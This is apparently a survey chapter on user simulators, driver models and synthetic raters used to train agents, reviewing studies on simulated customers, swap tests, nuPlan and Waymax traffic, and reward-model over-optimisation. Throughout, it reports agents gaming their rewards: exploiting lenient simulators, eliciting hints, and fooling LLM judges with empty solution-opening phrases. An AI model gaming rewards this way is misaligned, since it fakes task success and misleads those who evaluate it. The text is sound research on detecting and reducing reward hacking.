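People paid to play customers have to pursue the goal on their instruction sheet, so they can't lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and real customers, who were parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their children. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen gave a simulator a real conversation up to a certain point and asked it for the parent's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the writer seemed to buying.

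Parents who never paid resisted the sale in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones. They considered a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked the price. For parents who eventually paid, the simulator was nearly right on average.

The error was largest after a sales pitch, when the customer was considering a purchase in 45.3% of real replies and 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Training that rewards an agent for keeping customers interested would therefore favour pitching. An agent rewarded only for sales might have less to exploit, because 4.3% of both real and simulated messages from non-buyers suggested that a purchase was imminent.

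Chen also told the simulator it could be uninterested or impatient. This removed most of the average error, but the simulator resisted too much when it played parents who had paid. It had become more reluctant in every role, and its behaviour still did not distinguish the parents who would leave. These results come from one service, and language models assigned all the labels, although the pattern held with a labelling model from another company.

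Simulated users can also be too argumentative. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real chats in which an assistant clearly disputed or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of their replies to a challenge and 8.2% of those to an endorsement. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back in 27.1% of its replies in both cases. Four of the five simulators Huang tried pushed back more than people did.

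The GPT-6 Luna simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It objected 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct belief and 58.1% of the time when the belief was wrong, even though it was playing the person who held that belief. For real users, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. Training an assistant to avoid objections would therefore strongly reward accuracy with this simulator, but with real users it would reward agreement more than accuracy. The simulator's error might produce a better assistant, though one that real users contradict more often. Language models judged which beliefs were correct, and the main judge came from the same family as the simulator.

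### Too forgiving

In one airline task from Zhou and colleagues, the agent pulled up a reservation for the wrong trip. The human customer bluntly said it was the wrong reservation, and later said so again. When GPT-4o played the customer and a similar mix-up occurred, it apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched reservation. An agent that trains with such a customer is penalized little for its mistakes.

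Recorded coding sessions allow a more systematic check because they show when real developers objected to an agent's work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 sessions with new agents. Because a recorded reply may make no sense once a new agent takes a different route, the simulator works from a list of what the developer wanted, what would satisfy each request and what prompted it. After each turn, it checks the agent's work against the list and writes a reply in the developer's style.

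Kim and colleagues compared it with three other simulators. A goal-prompted simulator receives the developer's aims and a plain instruction to reply as the user. SWE-Interact plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. SWE-Together decides when to send the developer's recorded messages. The table gives the share of replays in which each simulator made an error at least once. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels agreed substantially with one researcher's.

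| Simulator | Asks for something too early | Asks for work the developer never wanted | Lets the agent continue where the developer stepped in | Leaves out a request that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

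The fourth column shows the error that is too lenient. When a new agent did something that was not in the recording, SWE-Together's simulated user usually had no suitable message, so it accepted the work or told the agent to continue. If a training reward counted the absence of complaints as success, an agent could exploit this by departing from the recorded route. Requests for unwanted work are too harsh, since they make the agent use extra turns through no fault of its own.

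A further test used two agents per session, one told to repeat the actions the developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them should score higher on a measure that combines goals met with the number of messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf as the user, it scored higher in 66.3% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. With the other three simulators, it scored higher in 50.6% to 55.6% of comparisons, none of which was statistically distinguishable from chance. Yet SWE-Together was almost as good as SWE-WhatIf at reproducing the developer's next message in the original recording (51.3 against 53.2 points out of 100).

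### Too informative

Simulated users can put more information into each message than real people do. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a person returning an air purifier was unsure which order it was and gave a name and postcode when the agent asked for them. The conversation took eight turns. The customer simulated by GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8B's messages contained an average of 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people. The problem was worse in the goal-prompted coding simulator, which tended to state all its aims in its first few messages.

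When simulated customers give all their details up front, training would reward an agent for exploiting this by acting at once, because asking a question uses a turn and gains nothing if the customer has already given the answer. When a real customer leaves details out, the same habit leads the agent to guess. The resulting drop in performance comes from both exploitation and distribution shift, because the agent also gets little practice at drawing out missing details.

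Simulated customers also make fewer mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged the customer alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40.0% of those with simulators. An agent that learns from simulated failures will mostly learn to carry out instructions correctly. It will get less practice at noticing when a customer has misread the task or asked for the wrong thing.

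### Too uniform

In Zhou and colleagues' study, 29.0% of messages from people had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of messages from GPT-4o. Outcomes also differ among real customers. In Seshadri and colleagues' American sample, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with the simulated customer also predicted results for the second group less accurately.

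Uniformity among simulated people mainly causes distribution shift and earns an agent no reward by itself. But it makes other errors easier to exploit, because a trick that works on one simulated customer will work on nearly all of them. In a varied population, the same trick would fail often enough to lower its average reward.

Telling a simulator to behave less uniformly can make it less like real people overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might succeed.

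### Simulated shoppers and viewers

The early concern with language-model simulators for recommendation was leakage. Developers told the simulator which film to want, and Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that this answer could leak into the conversation and inflate the recommender's score. An agent could exploit this by getting the simulator to reveal the title instead of learning the user's taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) found that simulators mentioned a narrower range of items than real users, matched human preferences poorly and gave incoherent feedback.

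Leakage still occurs in user simulators. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a simulator variant whose messages include items from the user's history word for word. A recommender could read the history from the conversation instead of learning to ask about the user's taste.

An agent can also exploit the order of a list. *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that simulated users' choices depend heavily on where an item appears, and that telling the simulator the order is random reduces the effect. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found simulators especially susceptible to this effect when they worked from a raw list of past choices. Real people also favour the top of a list, so an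 agent exploits the simulator only to the extent that the simulator's preference is stronger than real people's.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated shoppers react to bad service as people do, which is closer to what training needs. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and two clothing recommenders, one helpful and one deliberately made confusing and bad at searching. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with the bad one.

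The researchers then gave two simulators data from the helpful recommender only. They fine-tuned one on this data and showed the other similar conversations as examples. When paired with the bad recommender, both simulators showed more frustration and accepted fewer suggestions, much as people had. A simulator that worked from a prompt alone adapted less realistically. Because an agent learns from differences in reward, training will only weakly favor good service if a simulated shopper is almost as happy with bad service.

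### How Waymo scores simulated traffic

In 2023, Montali and colleagues introduced the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for driver models. Each model receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 eight-second continuations of the scene. The scoring program then measures features such as the vehicles' speed, acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions and departures from the road.

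For each feature, the program makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability of the recorded value. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, the probability is about 0.25. The realism score is a weighted average of these probabilities, between 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions and leaving the road. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because real driving varies and an accurate histogram spreads its probability over many values.

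The leading models in 2025 scored about 0.785 and differed by only thousandths of a point. Several were based on SMART, which predicts traffic in half-second pieces. The scores come from simulations in which one model drives every vehicle, so each simulated driver meets only others that behave roughly as people did in the recordings. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model reacts to a trained car that forces its way into small gaps.

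### Realism and training value

A simulator can resemble people closely on one measure and poorly on another. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most accurate success rates of all 31 simulators, with an average error of 8.1 percentage points, the same as between groups of people. But its overall index was 60.3, near the bottom. GPT-5.1 had a much better index, 73.5, but its success rates were off by 17.2 points. A developer choosing between the two by the index would pick the one that estimates the agent's success rate less accurately.

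Some differences are easy to detect but probably harmless. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier that told human from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one using only words and word pairs reached 92%. If a simulator uses unusual words but accepts and rejects the same recommendations as a person, the wording need not change what an agent learns. Meshi and colleagues leave open how faithful a simulator has to be for training.

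These comparisons would also miss an important kind of error, in which an odd message like those Lin and Tomlin describe wins over a simulated user but no human. Chen and Huang both started from real people's conversations with existing assistants, and Zhou and colleagues used an agent that had not trained against any of the simulators.

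## Swap tests: changing the simulated person after training

An agent that trains against a human model can discover errors in the model that no comparison of ordinary behaviour would reveal. Researchers use swap tests to look for the effects of such discoveries. They train an agent with human model A, freeze its policy, and then score it with both A and a held-out human model B. Because the agent, the tasks and the scoring rule stay the same, any difference in score must come from the change of partner or from chance.

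An agent trained with simulated human A may do worse with simulated human B because B is a harder partner. To test for this, researchers can train a second agent with B and test both agents with both partners. If one agent does worse than the other with the same partner, that partner's difficulty can't explain the gap. But agents normally do somewhat better with the partner they trained with, as a taxi driver does in a familiar city, and this advantage need not come from the partner's errors. Researchers therefore need further evidence before calling an agent's dependence on one human model exploitation.

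### Traffic that brakes and traffic that cannot

Fu and colleagues published an early four-way test of this kind with Waymax in 2023. Each scene began with one second of recorded traffic and ran for eight more. In one version, the other vehicles kept to their recorded paths but took their speeds from the IDM, so they could brake for the trained car but not steer around it. In the other, they repeated their recorded movements exactly (log replay). The agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action so the agent can pick the best. It lost a point for every tenth of a second in a collision or off the road, and gained nothing for making progress. The table gives averages over three training runs.

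| Trained in | Tested in | Runs with a collision | Runs that left the road | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM traffic | IDM traffic | 6.50% | 3.74% | 178% |
| IDM traffic | Log replay | 25.15% | 4.91% | 163% |
| Log replay | IDM traffic | 4.91% | 4.31% | 215% |
| Log replay | Log replay | 8.67% | 5.16% | 194% |

The IDM-trained agent collided 3.9 times as often once the other cars stopped reacting, based on figures from Fu and colleagues, although they write that the rate was over four times as high. They believe the agent overfitted to the IDM drivers or exploited them, since these drivers stop to avoid hitting it.

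Log replay is a flawed partner for this test. The trained cars drove 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the human drivers had, so they were often in places where the human drivers had not been, and the recorded traffic could not react to them. An attentive driver in the other car would have prevented some of the collisions, and Fu and colleagues themselves call such collisions unrealistic.

The agent trained in log replay collided in only 8.67% of runs in replayed traffic, although it covered even more distance than the IDM-trained agent. Unresponsive traffic therefore doesn't force a car with this network and reward to crash a quarter of the time, and the IDM-trained agent lacked a skill that the other agent had learned.

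It is less clear that the IDM-trained agent exploited anything. An agent that exploits a human model should do better with that model, but in IDM traffic this agent collided more often than the one trained in replay. It left the road slightly less often, but not by enough to make up the difference. Three training runs of each kind are not many, but the result suggests that IDM drivers prevent many of the collisions an agent would otherwise learn from, so an agent trained among them learns less about avoiding other cars. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' suggestion that the agent had little incentive to learn this skill. If this explanation is right, the result is mainly distribution shift. Collision rates alone can't settle whether the agent exploited IDM drivers, because they don't show whether it had learned to cut in front of other cars and rely on them to brake.

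Both agents were also weak drivers. In IDM traffic, the better one collided about as often as a policy trained by behavioural cloning to copy human drivers, which collided in 4.59% of runs. A more capable agent might have found better ways to exploit traffic that brakes.

### From the IDM to learned traffic

A test partner that reacts avoids the main flaw of log replay. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars in the nuPlan simulator with SMART, the model that predicts traffic in half-second pieces. They trained SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenes and had every car make the move the model rated most probable. Over eight seconds, SMART cars strayed an average of 0.75 metres from where the real cars had gone, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars.

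In each scene, a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, drove for 15 seconds. Its score, from 0 to 100, rises with progress, comfort and the time separating the car from a possible collision. If the planner causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, it scores zero for that scene.

Hagedorn and colleagues count 14 planners, including a replay of the human driver's recorded path. On a standard set of 1,090 scenes, 12 of the other 13 scored 2 to 8 points lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, and one stayed level. The researchers conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, because IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early.

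That conclusion concerns testing more than training. Six of the planners learned by imitating recorded drivers, so they had no training reward to gain from IDM cars, yet they lost the most, 5.2 points on average. Their developers may still have favoured designs that did well in IDM traffic, which is a weaker form of the same selection. The recorded human path, which involved no simulator training, lost 4 points, from 80 to 76. A loss of a few points is evidently normal in this swap, even when exploitation is impossible.

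CaRL was the only planner in the comparison trained by reinforcement learning, and it trained in nuPlan's simulated IDM traffic. When SMART traffic replaced IDM, its score fell from 93 to 90, a smaller drop than the human path's, and it ranked first. On 280 harder scenes its score fell from 85 to 82, still eight points ahead of the next planner, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best. CaRL lost points for progress and time to collision, but its collision score improved slightly. An agent that had learned to rely on other cars braking should have collided more. In most of these scenes, then, the skills CaRL learned with a crude driver model carried over to a more realistic one.

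Dense traffic was harder for it. Hagedorn and colleagues also ran 30 scenes in which the car had to change lanes, ten at each of three traffic densities. The table shows how five of the planners scored, first with the IDM and then with SMART.

| Planner | How it was built | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning in IDM traffic | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
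| PDM-Closed | Rules | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 27 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

At high density, CaRL dropped from third place among the 13 planners to seventh. Hagedorn and colleagues take this as a sign that CaRL is sensitive to the traffic it trained in. In one scene they illustrate, it suddenly changed lanes inside a junction and collided with a car controlled by SMART. One would expect this from a planner that had learned to push in and let others brake.

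But the evidence for that explanation is weak. With ten scenes per density, a single collision can lower the score by up to 10 points, so four bad scenes could account for the whole drop. CaRL's scores in IDM traffic fell from 63 to 38 and then rose to 66 as density increased, which suggests that individual scenes mattered more than density. Across all 30 scenes, CaRL lost about 7 points and PDM-Closed about 8. PlanCNN and GC-PGP both fell from 61 to 0 in dense traffic, though neither had trained in IDM traffic.

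Dense SMART traffic often left no room for a safe lane change. The planners with built-in rules coped better because they tended to stay in their lane, while the fully learned ones failed more abruptly. A planner can fail to hold back because it learned that others will make room or because it rarely encountered situations where it had to, and the scores look the same either way.

Some scores rose after the swap because the IDM can make a test too hard as well as too easy. An IDM car ignores vehicles in the next lane, so it makes no room for a planner trying to change lanes. When the planner is also an IDM, neither car reacts to the other until they share a lane. With SMART, the IDM planner gained 9 points in lane changes and 12 when driving past pick-up and drop-off areas. Averaging over all scenes hides the fact that some scores rose while others fell.

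### A different replacement changes the ranking

*nuPlan-R* also replaces the IDM in nuPlan, but with a diffusion model, which generates movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the car under test, judged by their distance, relative speed and direction. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

The two research teams tested several of the same planners on the same set of hard scenes and got nearly identical scores with the IDM, so the differences after the swap must come mainly from the new traffic.

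| Planner | How it was built | IDM → SMART | IDM → diffusion model and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |
| IDM as planner | Rules | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 43 → 41 | 43 → 46 |

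PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but lost to it by 8 in the mixed traffic. *nuPlan-R*'s explanation is that rule-based planners exploit the IDM's simplicity, whereas realistic traffic reveals the learned planners' ability to interact.

Another possible explanation is that the replayed cars leave the human driver's original path clear, so a planner that imitates humans is safer among them than one that chooses its own route. The human path's scores support this. On more ordinary scenes, it scored 94 in the mixed traffic. In tests by Hagedorn and colleagues on a different set of scenes, it scored 94 in pure log replay but only 76 with SMART.

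A developer who used only one of these replacements would be confident in a ranking that might be wrong. The comparison in *nuPlan-R* also included no planner trained by reinforcement learning, so it gives no direct evidence on whether training in IDM traffic leads to exploitation.

### How much of the shift comes from the scoring

Part of the change in score may be unrelated to how well the planners drive. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, point out that some scoring rules compare the car's position with the recorded human's. When the surrounding traffic reacts more, the scene moves further from the recording and the human's path becomes harder to follow. A planner then loses points for leaving that path even if its own route is just as good. Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that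 this partly explains the score changes in both nuPlan studies.

An empty two-lane road illustrates the problem. The recorded human drove in one lane, and a planner drives in the other with the same speed, steering and comfort. No rule about safety or traffic law can distinguish the two, but a rule that allows a deviation of up to 2.4 metres from the recorded path fails the planner.

To measure the effect, they ran their own motion controller in 150 recorded scenes in Waymax, with IDM cars around it. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, its average compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human's. On two rules tied to the recording, it was 10.1 points lower than the human's. The average for safety and law hides some real faults. For example, the controller's compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 points lower than the human's.

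Hajieghrary and colleagues showed that a score can fall without the driving getting worse, but they did not swap the traffic or use the nuPlan score. Hagedorn and colleagues describe the nuPlan score as built from progress, comfort, time to collision and serious failures, none of which is simply a distance from the recorded path.

The replayed human path by definition satisfies every rule tied to the recording, whatever the other cars do, so those rules cannot explain why its score fell by 5 points on the hard scenes with SMART or rose by 17 in the mixed traffic. Changes in the traffic must have caused those shifts. It is unclear how much of the change in the planners' own scores the objection explains. It does not affect the Waymax collision rates, because a collision counts wherever the human driver went.

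### Early swaps in dialogue

Dialogue researchers were swapping simulated users well before the driving studies. Schatzmann and colleagues found in 2005 that agents trained with a good simulator tend to do well with a variety of others, while agents trained with a poor one may do well only with that one, according to Dockes's 2021 Cambridge master's dissertation, *Building a Conversational User Simulator Using Generative Adversarial Networks*. Dockes also cites a 2019 comparison by Shi and colleagues (not the team that built the Taobao simulator). It found that agenda-based simulators, which work through a stack of pending moves, did better than neural ones, although neural networks were fashionable by then.

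Dockes used about 2,100 recorded conversations to build two simulated users for a restaurant-booking agent. Both had the same neural network architecture and produced moves, such as "state the type of food", instead of full sentences. One was trained by behavioural cloning to predict each real user's next move. The other was trained adversarially, as the Taobao simulator was, to fool a second network that tells real moves from simulated ones. On conversations that neither had seen, the cloned user was more faithful to real users by every measure Dockes used.

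She then trained ten agents with each simulated user, for 40,000 conversations per agent, and tested each agent in 3,000 conversations with each of three users. The third user, an agenda-based simulator, was not used in training. To see whether a looser fit to the data would help, she also trained agents with a version of the cloned user that had been trained on only one pass through its data. The table shows the agents' average success rates.

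| Agent trained with | Tested with cloned user | Tested with adversarial user | Tested with agenda-based user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned user | 71.7% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| Cloned user, trained briefly | 71.2% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial user | 71.6% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

Every group of agents did better with the unfamiliar agenda-based user than with the users from training, because the agenda-based user was easier. The transfer gap is therefore negative, at about −14 points for agents trained with the adversarial user, but this does not mean that the agents had learned to serve unfamiliar users better than familiar ones.

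Comparing agents that faced the same user is more informative. With the agenda-based user, agents trained against the adversarial simulator did better than those trained against the cloned user, by 5 points on average, although the adversarial simulator was less faithful. The briefly trained cloned user also produced slightly better agents than the fully trained one, even though it matched the recordings less well. How well a simulator predicted the next move was therefore a poor guide to how useful it was for training. Dockes suggests that extra randomness in the simulated user may help training, and she could not rule out that a less tightly fitted cloned user would do as well as the adversarial one.

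Among the agents trained with the adversarial user, those that scored higher with it tended to score lower with the agenda-based user, which looked like exploitation. But Dockes found that agents trained for only 20,000 conversations did significantly worse with the agenda-based user than fully trained ones. If the second half of training had mostly taught the agents to exploit the adversarial user, stopping early should have helped. The check is sensible, but it compares only two points in training and could miss a peak between them. Dockes had no time to test the agents with people, so the 5-point advantage was measured only with the agenda-based user, a hand-built program.

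### One customer at two temperatures

Swapping the simulated person only at the end of training cannot show when an agent's skill stopped carrying over. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this throughout training. It trains customer-service agents on artificial tasks, each with a set of company rules, a database and a simulated customer who wants something. The agent earns reward when an action brings the database closer to its correct final state and loses reward when an action breaks a rule. Because no language model rates the conversation, the simulated customer can help the agent earn reward only through what the customer writes, such as a hint or an early confirmation.

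Zeng and colleagues trained two agents, both 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer's temperature was 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word from a list of probabilities, and the temperature controls how random the draw is. A word that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1.0 is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely at 0.1. At the low temperature, the customer therefore gives almost the same answer whenever the agent sends the same message.

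The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and sooner. A predictable customer is easier to learn from, so this result alone is no reason to suspect that the agent exploited flaws in the simulated customer.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents at intervals on τ²-bench, an extended version of the customer-service test that Zhou and colleagues used with real customers. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the score of the agent from the low-temperature run rose and then fell. On retail tasks, it peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps, then dropped sharply. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the same agent's score stayed high to the end. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the agent from the low-temperature run.

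We would expect this pattern from exploitation, and the design rules out several other causes. GPT-4.1 may be a harder customer, but it was equally hard at every stage, so its difficulty can't explain a rise followed by a fall. The agent could still use the database and follow company rules with DeepSeek-V3.2, so it hadn't forgotten how to do either, and only its ability to deal with a different customer had deteriorated.

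The agent may simply have lost useful habits, such as asking for missing details, without learning any trick. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to phrase messages so that the simulator gives extra hints or favourable replies, but they offer this only as an example and do not identify the messages their agent used. The experiment used only one agent model and one pair of customer models, so performance is unlikely to peak at the same step in other setups.

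The result also affects how to read the paper's main finding. Its best agent, trained with the simulated customer at a temperature of 1.0, completed 79.5% of the τ²-bench tasks, up from 62.7% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test, while several of the rival agents faced GPT-4.1. The improvement may well be real, since training at the higher temperature held up in the smaller experiment, but testing with the training customer failed to reveal the problem in that experiment.

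### Why the second model is still not a person

A swap test is a good way to refute the claim that an agent's training score measures a general skill at serving customers. If the score collapses with another plausible simulated customer, the claim is false, whatever caused the collapse. A score that holds up is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because both simulated customers may share the error that the agent exploits. The test takes little compute, so it can be repeated throughout training.

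A swap test can mislead badly when both models share an error, as the merging car from the theory section shows. Merging earns +1 if the other driver yields and −10 if not. Suppose driver model A yields 95% of the time, driver model B 93% and real drivers 70%. The car's policy of always merging is worth +0.45 with A and +0.23 with B, so it appears to survive the swap with a modest loss. With real drivers it is worth −2.3, a much larger loss that the swap test misses because both models overestimate how often people yield.

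Simulated customers are likely to share errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 are both general assistants playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators of this kind were easier to serve than real people. An agent that benefited from this cooperativeness with one model could do just as well with the other. SMART and the IDM have less in common, but SMART was trained on recordings that contain few reckless merges. Hagedorn and colleagues also always used SMART's most probable move, which leaves out most of the unusual behaviour a merging car particularly needs to handle, such as a driver who is looking at a phone and fails to brake, since this is rarely the most probable case.

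A harsh test partner makes a policy look worse than it is. A replayed car never yields, so always merging would score −10 in log replay, far below its value on a real road. In this example, the drivers differ only in how often they yield, so a developer who knew that real drivers yield more often than replayed cars and less often than IDM cars could conclude that the true value lies between the two scores. But real drivers also swerve, hesitate and misread signals, so the Waymax collision rates of 6.50% and 25.15% are not reliable bounds on the real-world rate.

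Using several held-out models reduces the risk that all of them share an error with A, but it can't remove errors common to the whole family. Suh and colleagues, for example, tested their assistants with several simulators and with human participants. A model no longer counts as held out once developers use it to make choices. If Zeng and colleagues had kept the agent from the step where it scored highest with GPT-4.1, they would have selected it partly for luck, and that score would overstate its skill. They would then need to test it with another customer, preferably a human, to find out how good it was.

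## Synthetic raters: experiments where the true score is known

A swap test can show that an agent scores well with one simulated person and badly with another, but not which of the two is closer to real people. Researchers who study synthetic raters avoid this problem by choosing one rater in advance to define the true score. This "true" rater, usually a large model, compares pairs of outputs. The researchers fit a second rater to its choices, much as a company fits a reward model to the choices of paid annotators, and train the agent only on the second rater's scores. Because the true rater is a program, they can cheaply use it to score the agent throughout training and see when its scores diverge from the fitted rater's.

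### The rise and fall of the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design with language models that follow written instructions. The true rater was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built from human preferences for an earlier project. The researchers fitted smaller raters, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to as many as 90,000 of the true rater's choices. They then optimised against the fitted raters using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the agent writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one that the fitted rater scores highest.

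With both methods, the fitted rater's score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, a measure of how far the agent's answers have moved from its original ones. The gain in true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

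Each method has its own values of $\alpha$, which sets how fast the true score improves at first, and $\beta$, which sets how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

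Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the fitted rater's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the fitted rater would keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Random error alone would not explain the fall, because with independent, normally distributed noise the true score would keep rising, though more slowly than the fitted score.

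With a larger fitted rater, the true score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Fitting the rater on more comparisons also helped, but raters fitted on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger agent did not exploit the rater more. An agent with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that more capable agents might break the pattern by actively manipulating the rater.

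They found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as picking the best of many options whose values are normally distributed, with only noisy comparisons to go on. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

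Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Letting the agent move further than the data supports brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a true rater of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true score.

### Why inconsistent annotators matter

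Gao's true rater always gave the same verdict on the same pair of answers, but human annotators don't. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how this inconsistency affects training. They first asked GPT-4, with a single prompt, which of two answers was better. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did. But a single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of three GPT-4 verdicts only 10% of the time, while a single human verdict differed from the human majority 35% of the time.

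To reproduce this variability, Dubois and colleagues made 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, then reversed a quarter of their verdicts at random. They fitted separate reward models to the choices of people, this noisy pool and the single GPT-4 annotator, and optimised agents against each reward model. The agents' win rate against a reference model rose and then fell when the reward model was based on people or the noisy pool, but did not fall when it was based on the single GPT-4 annotator.

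They argue that inconsistent choices make the reward model less accurate, which leaves the agent more errors to exploit. Random reversals, which favour no particular kind of answer, seemed to cause some over-optimisation even without the 13 different annotators. An agent can therefore over-optimise even when the annotators have no systematic bias. The GPT-4 result is less reassuring than it looks because GPT-4 also judged the final answers, so the test would have missed any answers the agent found that GPT-4 overrates.

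Human judges preferred the agent to the reference model in 44% of comparisons before this training and 55% after training on human choices. Training on the single GPT-4 annotator's simulated choices helped less, raising the win rate to 50%, and the agent trained on the noisy pool won 43%. The noisy pool was better for predicting how training on human choices would go, but the more consistent GPT-4 annotator produced a better assistant.

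### Judges checked against correct answers

In mathematics and trivia, a rule or an answer key can serve as the true rater. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent trained on school maths with a small language model as its judge. Although the judge could see the correct answer, the scores it gave climbed steeply while the agent's accuracy on test problems peaked early. Larger judges can also fail. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with 72 billion parameters kept rewarding an agent whose output had collapsed into short phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them.

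An agent can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces output that triggers the flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which flaw an agent would exploit first. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, and multiplied how often the agent produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. If 2% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the agent earns about three undeserved rewards in a training step of 256 answers. A kind that makes up only 0.5% of answers earns about one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

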